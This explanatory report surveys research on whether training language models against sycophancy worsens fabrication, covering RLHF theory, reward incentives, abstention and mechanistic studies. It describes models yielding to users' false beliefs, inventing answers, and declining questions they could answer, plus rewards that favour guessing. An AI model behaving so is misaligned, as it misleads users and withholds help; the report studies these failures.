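# Whether reducing sycophancy or fabrication in language models makes the other worse

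## What sycophancy and fabrication are, and why training produces them

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece, and some of that text is false. This report concerns two kinds of false answer, sycophancy and fabrication. Sycophancy is shifting an answer or judgement toward what the user says or seems to want when the user has given no evidence for the shift. Fabrication is asserting as fact something the model has no adequate basis for, such as an invented citation or a guessed date. Developers train against both, but some researchers report that a model trained out of one failure may show more of the other, or may start refusing questions it could have answered. Testing these reports requires telling the two failures apart, which is harder than it sounds.

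The best way to test whether a false answer is sycophantic is to ask the model the same question twice, first without any user opinion or pressure and then with the user's opinion added. If the false answer appears only when the opinion is included, it is sycophantic. If it also appears on the neutral prompt, the user's opinion cannot be the cause. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define factual sycophancy as movement from the answer the model would otherwise give toward a user's mistaken and unsupported belief. They also hold that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes true.

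Fabrication is narrower than "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates errors that conflict with facts about the world from errors that conflict with the supplied text or instructions, and notes that a wrong answer may repeat a common human misconception. A model that misreads a document or repeats a popular misconception is not fabricating, because it has some basis for its answer.

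### One question in four versions

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, finished his doctoral dissertation in 2001. In May 2025, he and his co-authors asked three chatbots for its title, as they report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Each gave a wrong title and, without being asked, a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The question contained no opinion to agree with, so this is fabrication without sycophancy. The table starts with a question like theirs and adds three invented variants.

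| Version | What the user writes | A failing reply | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | In what year did Adam Kalai finish his dissertation? | "2005" | Fabrication |
| Suggestion | The same question, plus "I think it was 2005" | "2005", from a model that answers 2001 on the neutral version | Sycophancy |
| Objection | "That doesn't sound right to me", after the model has answered 2001 | An apology and another year | Sycophancy |
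| False premise | Why did Adam Kalai take until 2007 to finish his dissertation? | "He left for some years to work in industry" | Both |

The suggestion and the objection are pressured prompts, in which the user states an opinion or disputes the model's answer. The failing reply is the same word in the first two rows, so only the comparison with the neutral version shows which failure it is. A model that says 2005 both times has made the same error twice, and the user happened to share it. For this reason, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad kept only questions that their models answered correctly when asked neutrally, then counted how often a wrong suggestion changed the answer.

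Dropping a correct answer when the user objects without evidence, as in the third row, is yielding. If the model's first answer was wrong, however, a change is welcome. Suppose the model first said 2005, but the correct year is 2001. Changing to 2001 after the user quotes the title page is updating, and changing to 2001 after a bare objection is self-correction. Keeping 2005 after the user quotes the title page is a stubborn error. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy will score the stubborn error better than either correction.

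In the fourth version, which causes most of the trouble, the reply takes the year 2007 from the user and then adds a career break that nobody mentioned. Accepting the year is sycophantic, at least if the model gives 2001 when asked neutrally, and inventing the break is fabrication. In a well-studied case from mathematics, *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false but plausible, and tested ten models on 504 of them. The paper labels a reply "Sycophant" when the model misses the flaw and hallucinates a proof, so the label requires both failures. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of such replies, at 29% of problems.

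On the proof problems, GPT-5 failed in this way 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of the time when it could not. A good part of the measured sycophancy therefore seems to be inability to see that the statement is false, rather than deference. But greater ability has not removed the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, and that frontier models still frequently claimed to prove false statements drawn from research papers.

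*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes the same two steps in chatbots that accept a falsehood planted in a news question and then search for material consistent with it. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%.

How researchers classify false-premise failures affects any claim that sycophancy or fabrication worsens the other. If they count every such failure as sycophancy, training that only made the model better at spotting falsehoods will appear to reduce sycophancy. If they count the same replies as both, the two rates will rise and fall together by construction. Testing for each failure separately avoids this. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models about facts missing from a long document and, in a separate test, put false premises to them. None of the 5,760 replies to the first test invented the missing fact, and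 agreement with the false premise did not exceed 8.3% in any condition. But neither rate counts another failure, refusing to answer, which rose sharply on the false-premise test as the documents approached the longest text each model could take in.

### Two training pressures

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Some fabrication starts here. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a well-fitted model will make errors even if its training text contains none, because arbitrary facts follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training then turns this predictor into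 an assistant, and each of its two main methods adds its own pressure.

The first method is preference-based training. People, or another model acting as judge, compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and an optimiser adjusts the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. With human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and the assistant can learn to agree with users.

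Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when this happens. (Itai Shapira is the first author of the paper on in-context updating too.) They take prompts in which the user signals a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. RLHF maximises reward while penalising departure from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β the strength of the optimisation, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The probability of agreeing then changes by

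p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original probability of agreeing, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and non-agreeing replies, and Z is the rescaling constant. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimisation the condition is simpler still: agreeing replies must earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

For example, if a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and βr is one unit higher for every agreeing reply than for every correcting one, optimisation raises the rate of agreement to about 40%. If the model starts at 1%, the same reward gap raises the rate only to about 2.7%. The danger therefore lies in questions on which the model already wavers, because a model with a firm answer produces few agreeing replies for the reward to amplify. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can dominate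 m₁ and raise the rate of agreement even when the reward favours correction on average.

The theorem does not establish how often the condition holds, so the same authors measured it. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer or an objection, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The authors then applied a simple form of optimisation pressure by sampling several replies per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the others. As a remedy, they derived a penalty that is subtracted from the reward when a reply endorses a false belief. They proved that it is the smallest sufficient correction,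 but they did not train a model with it.

Human raters prefer agreement less than is usually assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three large sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from +23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters to −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to sample diverse values across five countries. These results don't contradict the theorem, which requires a preference for agreement only on prompts where the user is wrong, but they do mean that the effect will vary with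 whose preferences a developer collects.

A model acting as judge can introduce the same pressure without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and its instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward replies that avoid correcting a user who is factually wrong. For each of 20 such values, they trained a small model under instructions that stressed the value, and again under instructions that stressed its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions stressed the values and 36.9% when they stressed the opposites. The difference is modest, given that the team had picked the values for their likely effect.

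The second method is outcome-based training, in which "the reward depends only on final correctness" (*F-GRPO*, 2026). It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so there is no rater to flatter. But if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the reward favours guessing.

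Training can also reward false answers when only some answers are checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to say whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and received a reward r only if the input worked. The answer "correct" received a smaller reward b without any check. If the model finds a working input with probability p, calling a buggy program buggy has the higher expected reward when pr exceeds b. In their experiments, no run that met this condition ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct. But rewarding the answer "buggy" much more than this led to false reports of bugs. When pr was three times b, both of the code models they tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

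### Several behaviours under one name

So far in this report, "sycophancy" has meant agreement with a checkable falsehood, but researchers also use the word for many other behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Open agreement with checkable claims appears in 44 of the papers, and open praise of the user's abilities appears in 12.

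They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that preference learning is its main cause. But the experts disagreed widely about what counts as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect consistency. They rated yielding, in which a model changes from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback, as the most sycophantic behaviour. They disagreed about softened feedback and a deferential tone.

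A model's ranking can depend on which kind of sycophancy is measured. SycEval, a benchmark of factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice, ranks it as the least. Both rankings may well be right. Factual sycophancy is the relevant kind to compare with fabrication, because its answers can be judged false. A finding that a training method reduces flattery is weak evidence about the method's effect on factual sycophancy.

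There may be divisions within factual agreement too. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put 948 situations involving social pressure to one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, under instructions that gave it a harmony-seeking, an ingratiating or a conflict-avoiding character. Two further conditions were a neutral baseline and a control told not to be sycophantic. The replies looked much alike, and a judge model that saw only the text picked the right one of the five conditions 57.8% of the time. But from the fourteenth layer onward, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations told the three characters apart without error.

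The perfect score is limited evidence because the model received different instructions in each condition, and its activations were almost bound to reflect them. When the instructions were removed and only the situations differed, the classifier still scored 96.7%, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it may be picking up regularities in the wording of the situations. They also found that the three modes share one dominant direction in the activations, and that deleting the directions they had identified for a mode barely changed the output. The study gives some reason to think that one agreement score can combine different internal states, but it does not show that each state needs its own remedy.

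### Declining to answer, and keeping score

A model that lacks an answer can abstain instead of agreeing with the user or inventing one, either by saying "I don't know" or by declining to give a factual answer. Abstention is excess refusal when the model could have answered correctly and safely. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were told to abstain when evidence was lacking. They gave no unsupported answers on a 50-item test, but they also declined 10% of the items they could have answered. Some training rewards try to prevent excess refusal. The one in *Abstain-R1* (2026) subtracts a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question but nothing for a wrong answer, so a wrong guess scores better than abstaining. A model can also respond with evasive agreement, endorsing or echoing the user's claim without making a checkable claim of its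 own.

Abstaining at the right moments depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives many answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration alone does not prevent fabrication, because a calibrated model may assign a date a 30% probability and still state it without expressing doubt.

Researchers usually measure sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that a model changes to the user's wrong answer under pressure. A judge model classifies open-ended replies, and the score depends on its rules. In *SPINE* (2026), the judge counts a collapse only when the model asserts the false premise in its own voice and without conditions, and it separately records whether the reply still contains the correct fact. The judge in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) classifies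 "I don't know" and refusals as "neither", so a model can lower its agreement rate by declining to answer, without correcting anyone more often. The number of turns also matters. In a conversation in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model rejects the myth that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, maintains its answer through three objections, and then gives in. To measure fabrication, researchers ask neutral questions whose answers they know, or which have no answer, and count correct replies, wrong replies and abstentions. The most common problem with this method is automatic matching against a list of accepted answers, which marks a correct reply as wrong when its wording is not on the list.

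## What it would mean for the two failures to trade off

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop adopting users' false answers, and the model then fabricates more. A trade-off is one of several possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. The table lists five possible relations between the failures and what each predicts when training suppresses sycophancy. The same predictions apply, with the two failures swapped, when training suppresses fabrication.

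| Relation | What happens to fabrication | What better training could do |
|---|---|---|
| True frontier | It rises under every training method, once the model has reached its best achievable pair of error rates | Choose another pair of rates, or improve the model's knowledge or judgement so that both rates can fall |
| Displacement | It rises on the same pressured prompts, and stays the same on neutral ones | Turn the new false claims into abstentions |
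| Spillover from crude training | It changes on prompts the training did not address, in either direction | Avoid the change by using more varied examples |
| Independence | It stays the same | Treat each failure separately |
| Common cause | It falls too, on neutral prompts as well, if the training reaches the cause | Reduce both failures at once |

These relations can overlap. Two failures with separate causes can still displace each other, because a model that stops giving one reply has to give another.

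### One hundred pressured prompts

An invented example shows how displacement works. A model receives 100 questions, and the user believes a false answer to each. The model repeats the user's answer 40 times, gives a different false answer 10 times, abstains 10 times and answers correctly 40 times. Of the 40 questions on which it agrees with the user, it could have answered 25 correctly. Training then stops it from agreeing. Those 25 replies become correct, but on the other 15 questions the model must either guess or abstain. The table assumes that its guesses are wrong.

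| Reply | Before training | After, if it guesses | After, if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| The user's false answer | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own false answer | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Abstention | 10 | 10 | 25 |

If the model guesses, fabrications rise from 10 to 25, yet its tendency to fabricate may not have changed. Before the training, it might also have invented answers to the same 15 questions if they had been asked neutrally, but it repeated the user's false suggestions instead. In that case, a test on neutral prompts would give the same fabrication rate before and after the training.

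The total number of false answers, meanwhile, falls from 50 to 25. More generally, suppose training removes S sycophantic replies, the model knows the answer to a share k of those questions, and it guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest. The training then adds S(1 − k)g fabrications, which here is 40 × 0.375 × 1 = 15. This number cannot exceed S, so displacement alone cannot raise the total number of false answers on these prompts. If the total rises, the training must also have done something else, such as making correct answers wrong. But a lower total is not better in every respect, because an invented answer may give users a new false belief, whereas a sycophantic reply repeats one they already had.

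The example also contains a real trade-off, though the model starts far from the point where it applies. Suppose the developer allows the model to abstain at most 10 times. It must then answer at least 90 questions, and it knows only 65 of the answers, so at least 25 replies will be false. Each false reply must either repeat the user's false claim or be the model's own fabrication. Training can reduce the number of sycophantic replies from 40 to 15 without adding fabrications, because the model knows the correct answers to those 25 questions. After that, each further sycophantic reply that training removes becomes a fabrication. Two experiments on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a trade-off exists, depending on how far each reduced sycophancy.

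The limit disappears if the developer allows 35 abstentions, because the model can then answer the 65 questions it would get right and decline the rest. None of those abstentions would be an excess refusal. But this requires the model to identify which questions it would get right, and real models do so imperfectly.

### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

The difference can be shown on a graph with the number of sycophantic replies on the horizontal axis and the number of fabrications on the vertical axis. Each version of the model is a point, and the ideal is the bottom left corner, where both numbers are zero. With at most 10 abstentions, the frontier is a straight line from 25 on the vertical axis to 25 on the horizontal axis, and no point can lie below it. The original model gives 40 sycophantic replies and 10 fabrications. It can reach the line by cutting sycophantic replies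 to 15 with no added fabrications. After that, it can reduce sycophancy only by moving up the line, which ends at 25 fabrications and no sycophantic replies. If the model learns 10 more of the answers, the line moves toward the corner and runs from 15 on one axis to 15 on the other.

A model can move along the line just by changing its threshold. For example, it can become less ready to accept a user's claims without getting any better at judging which ones deserve acceptance. Shifting the line itself requires better knowledge or better discrimination.

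Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, gives each of these a number. Take the decision to answer or abstain. Let H be the share of questions the model answers among those it knows, and F the share it answers among those it doesn't know. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ measures discrimination, and c measures how strict the threshold is. A model that answers 69% of the questions it knows and 31% of those it doesn't has a d′ of about 1. With a stricter threshold, it might answer 50% and 16%. It now fabricates half as often, but it also withholds more answers it knows, and d′ is still 1. A model with a d′ of 2 could answer 84% and 16%.

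Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured threshold and discrimination in 44 open models. They asked the models whether an action is wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. To move the threshold, they steered a model toward acting and trained an unsteered copy to imitate it. In four models, this moved the threshold without significantly changing discrimination, and accuracy rose by one to five points. Training on the correct answers instead improved discrimination and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

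The threshold change carried over to six other benchmarks, but the gain in discrimination did not. Accuracy on those benchmarks generally rose where a model had been too cautious and fell or stayed flat where it had been too ready to act. Dong and colleagues did not study sycophancy, but if the same asymmetry holds there, it would help explain why developers run into apparent trade-offs. A general reluctance to agree would spread easily to new subjects, but a model would have to learn again in each one how to judge when to agree.

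A fabrication rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of change. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model that withholds answers at random lowers its hallucination rate "without improving a single decision". If 20 of its 100 answers are false and it withholds 50 of the 100 at random, about 10 false answers remain, but about a fifth of the answers it gives are still false. The paper therefore compares methods by their error rates when they answer the same share of questions.

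Some apparent trade-offs reflect only the limits of one method. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately and sometimes backfired. When they had the models consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell almost to zero and the models still responded to evidence. However, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that yielding to users and updating on evidence often fell together, even when the training aimed to separate them. Neither result concerns fabrication directly.

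### Spillover and independence

Spillover requires only training examples that fit more than one rule, not a frontier or a shared cause. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses an example from earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues. A model trains on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always supplies the correct answer and the model confirms it. The intended rule is to check the answer before confirming it, but confirming it without checking fits the examples equally well. After training, the model also confirms wrong answers.

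Anti-sycophancy training can teach a model to contradict users who are right. If the user is wrong in every training example, the model earns as much reward for contradicting the user as for checking the claim. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) warns that models trained simply to be sceptical can reject true information from users. A developer who sees this side effect should change the examples before concluding that sycophancy and fabrication trade off.

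*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that the two failures are independent. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey found a small set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that respond to false statements both in isolation and when a user asserts them. Silencing these heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. So a very large change in sycophancy can leave factual judgement almost unchanged. But the intervention raised sycophancy instead of reducing it, and judging whether a statement is true differs from recalling a date or a citation. A model could judge statements just as well while fabricating more or less often.

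### The argument for a common cause

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed theory linking the two failures. It uses Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept from economics that describes agents who act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world. Such an agent can keep behaving badly if its behaviour produces evidence that seems to justify it.

1. Reward premise: training rewards a proxy for truth. Raters approve of an agreeing reply with probability p_S and an honest one with probability p_H, and p_S may be high even when the user is wrong.
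2. One-axis premise: the agent describes what earns approval with a single number θ. It expects agreement to succeed with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent raters who usually like both.
3. Learning premise: the agent chooses the θ that best fits the feedback on its own replies, then gives whichever reply that θ favours.
4. Sycophancy result: honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if, and only if, p_H is above one half and p_S is below it.
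5. Substitution: put fluency in place of agreement and factual accuracy in place of honesty, and the same result holds for hallucination.

The sycophancy result is stronger than it may look. If a share π of the agent's replies agree with the user, the best-fitting value is

θ = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreeing replies and 80% of honest ones. An agent that always agrees sets θ to 0.6, so it expects honesty to succeed only 40% of the time and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest sets θ to 0.2, so it expects agreeing to succeed only 20% of the time and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two settles on agreeing if it starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time, and on honesty if it starts below that. An agent that knew both approval rates would choose honesty from any starting point. If raters usually reject both kinds of reply, the mistaken agent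 switches back and forth, because whichever it is doing looks worse than the alternative.

The mathematics is sound given the premises, but it doesn't show that sycophancy and fabrication have a common cause. Xu and colleagues say that they obtain the hallucination result by renaming the variables, and any two-way choice with the same one-axis mistake would give the same result. Similarly, a pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation without either affecting the other.

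The two halves of the theory share no quantities. Sycophancy depends on the approval rates for agreeing and honest replies, and hallucination depends on separate rates for fluent falsehoods and accurate replies. A developer could lower the reward for agreement until sycophancy disappeared without changing the reward for fluent falsehoods. As written, the model therefore allows the two failures to be independent. To predict that both fall together, it would need a further premise, for example that the agent treats agreement and fluency as one quality and uses a single θ for both. Changing that θ could then reduce both failures.

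The theory also cannot represent displacement, because its agent can only agree or tell the truth. If it stops agreeing, it must tell the truth. This excludes cases like the 15 questions in the example above, where the model doesn't know the true answer.

The remaining premise is the one-axis premise. Its loose form, that a model cannot tell agreement from truth, conflicts with Pandey's evidence. Across twelve open models, he found that the heads that respond to false statements also respond when a user asserts one, even in models that then agree. He concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. But this finding does not refute the formal version, which concerns what the agent expects raters to reward. An agent could recognise a false statement and still expect raters to dislike a correction.

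Another reason to doubt the formal version as an account of training is that RLHF does not require a model to form an estimate like θ. In the theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, agreement falls if every correcting reply gets a higher reward than every agreeing one, and one half has no special role. The same is true of the agent described by Xu and colleagues when its assumptions are correct. Xu and colleagues offer the one-axis mistake as a simple, representative case and do not measure it in a model during training.

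### The experiments on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each trial, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT at each of 50 steps. Each choice received a random reward of 0 or 1, with the reward probabilities p_S and p_H fixed throughout the trial. The prompt included the 10 most recent results. The researchers ran ten trials at each point on a ten-by-ten grid of reward probabilities and recorded what the models did at the end.

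The results resemble the theory's predictions. Models settled on correcting the user when correcting usually earned a point and agreeing usually did not, and on agreeing when the rewards were reversed. When both actions usually earned a point, the models' final behavior differed between trials. When neither usually did, they switched between the two most often.

The experiments show that models can get stuck agreeing even when honesty is well rewarded, but they provide less evidence about why. A much cruder rule, repeating an action after a point and switching after a zero, would produce much of the same pattern. A model following that rule would switch on 80% of steps if both actions succeeded 20% of the time, but on only 20% of steps if both succeeded 80% of the time. In the second case, its long runs of one action would make short trials differ from one another. The rule cannot be the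 whole explanation, because it would leave noticeable agreement in the region where Xu and colleagues report almost none. But the results do not establish that the models held the one-axis belief.

They also don't show that training has the same effect. The researchers didn't change any model's weights, and used the ten results in the prompt as a substitute for learning. They also instructed each model, in the prompt, to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to consult the history to see what earned it, so a model that agreed because agreement had been scoring well was following its instructions.

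Xu and colleagues present the experiments as covering sycophancy, hallucination and a simple form of deception, but the models could only agree with the user or correct the user. They could not abstain or invent an answer. The user was always wrong, and no question was neutral. The experiments therefore did not test fabrication and cannot show whether sycophancy and fabrication fall together, trade off or are unrelated.

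### Looking for the cause inside the model

More direct evidence would come from changing one part of a model and measuring both failures. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *H-Neurons*. In six models, they identified neurons (fewer than one in a thousand) whose activity predicted whether an answer to a trivia question would be false. They then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed more misleading context, gave in to users' objections more often and complied with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply and that fabrication is one result, because a model that invents an answer is also giving the user what they asked for.

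This is better evidence for a common cause than a shared equation is, because one intervention changed several behaviours at once. But none of those four tests measures fabrication on neutral questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on ordinary trivia questions. Silencing the neurons identified in the study lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop may not count against a common cause, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, and the model may have fabricated less and refused more. Of 22 such neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with others that the method had not selected, so the method may pick somewhat arbitrary members of a larger group.

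Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same neurons predict errors across subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their detectors scored 0.783 on the subject they were built for and 0.563 on others. They conclude that hallucination has no single mechanism. However, several of their tasks were classifications, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong label is an error but not a fabrication. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a shared cause of sycophancy and fabrication than against a single cause of all errors.

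In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues argue instead that sycophancy comes from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases. This does not rule out approval as the origin, because a habit learned from raters could persist even when the user will not see the answer. But if their account is right, reducing sycophancy should have little effect on fabrication on neutral prompts, which contain no claim for the model to overweight. It would be more likely to make the model less willing to accept a correction.

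## Does training against sycophancy make models stubborn?

One reported side effect of training against sycophancy is stubbornness. A model that learns not to yield may also stop accepting corrections, and so keep wrong answers that the user has given it good reason to change. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Data premise: the training examples reward the model for keeping its answer when a user disagrees.
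2. Discrimination premise: the model cannot tell pressure from evidence.
3. Conclusion: the model also keeps its answer when the user offers evidence, so it makes more stubborn errors.

Both premises are too strong. Some developers include training examples that reward changing an answer, and models respond differently to evidence than to bare assertion. But the argument still holds in a weaker form, because a model may be able to tell evidence from bare assertion without its training method making use of that ability.

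### What the examples reward

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not it comes with a user's opinion. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, added a user's preference for a wrong option, and used the model's own answer to the question without that preference as the target. Because the user is wrong in every example, a model can match every target without considering what the user claims.

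The way sycophancy is scored can also favor stubborn models. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, the benchmark of factual rebuttals, counts any change in correctness toward its overall sycophancy rate, including a change from wrong to right. SycEval also reports the two directions separately, but a developer who chose among several trained models by the lowest overall rate might pick the most stubborn one.

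The remedy is to include training examples in which the model should give way. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, expanded each debate into a tree of possible replies, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. They drew pairs of replies from these trees, some in which the better reply held firm and others in which it gave way, and trained models on one kind of pair alone or on a balanced mixture.

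Before training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation from a persuasive opponent 61% of the time. Training it only to resist cut this to 15%, but the model then resisted too much on a test in which half the cases called for giving way. Training it both to resist and to give way cut the rate to 23%. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 40% before this balanced training, but left it at 73% afterward. Across three models, average accuracy on the mixed test rose from 48.9% to 63.9%.

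The gap between 15% and 23% may be noise rather than a loss of resistance from balanced training, because the resist-only figure had a standard deviation of 13.6 points across training runs. The balanced models also learned something narrower than weighing evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model switched answers when it already gave the proposed answer a high probability and its own a low one, so it could still accept a plausible falsehood.

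### Can models tell pressure from evidence?

In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues also varied the source of the false claim. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a reference work than when the user merely believed it. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

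So the discrimination premise is false if it means that models treat all claims alike. However, these models responded to a description of support, which a user can write whether or not the support exists. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned the answer swayed most of the models nearly as much as a real result from the tool. Since much of the evidence a model receives comes through users, a model that learns to discount what users say could also discount a good deal of evidence.

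Steering a model away from sycophancy can also reduce its agreement with true statements, even when it represents the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with each of two opposite statements. On many matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, it agreed with both. Buchan then steered the model with a direction computed from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing. This reduced agreement on such topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the earth is round, by 14%. The steering affected both kinds of agreement even though their activations lay in largely separate regions. The experiment provides less evidence about factual sycophancy, because the model agreed with plain falsehoods less than 6% of the time before steering.

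### Measuring yielding and updating separately

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, by Huanhuan Ma and colleagues, directly tests the argument's conclusion on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model answers a question without feedback, then receives a follow-up message. In a pressure message, the user proposes a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?". An evidence message contains a reference note that supports the correct answer. Another version introduces the same note with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim.

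Write ŷ₀ for the first answer, ŷ₁ for the revised answer and y* for the correct one. The two rates are

yielding = P(ŷ₁ ≠ y* | ŷ₀ = y*, pressure)

updating = P(ŷ₁ = y* | ŷ₀ ≠ y*, evidence)

Yielding is a share of initially correct answers, and updating is a share of initially wrong ones, so no question counts toward both. The questions come from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems with five options).

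Before any training, the two Llama models yielded more than 70% of the time on average, Gemma 50% and Qwen3 17%. All four updated on 54–64% of their wrong answers when they received the note. Every model updated less when the note came in the user's voice, with Gemma's average rate falling from 59.8% to 44.7%.

Ma and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better reply in each pair without a separate reward model. The anti-pressure training set rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, another set rewarded correcting a wrong answer when given evidence, and a joint set combined the two. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B.

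| Dataset | Training set | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
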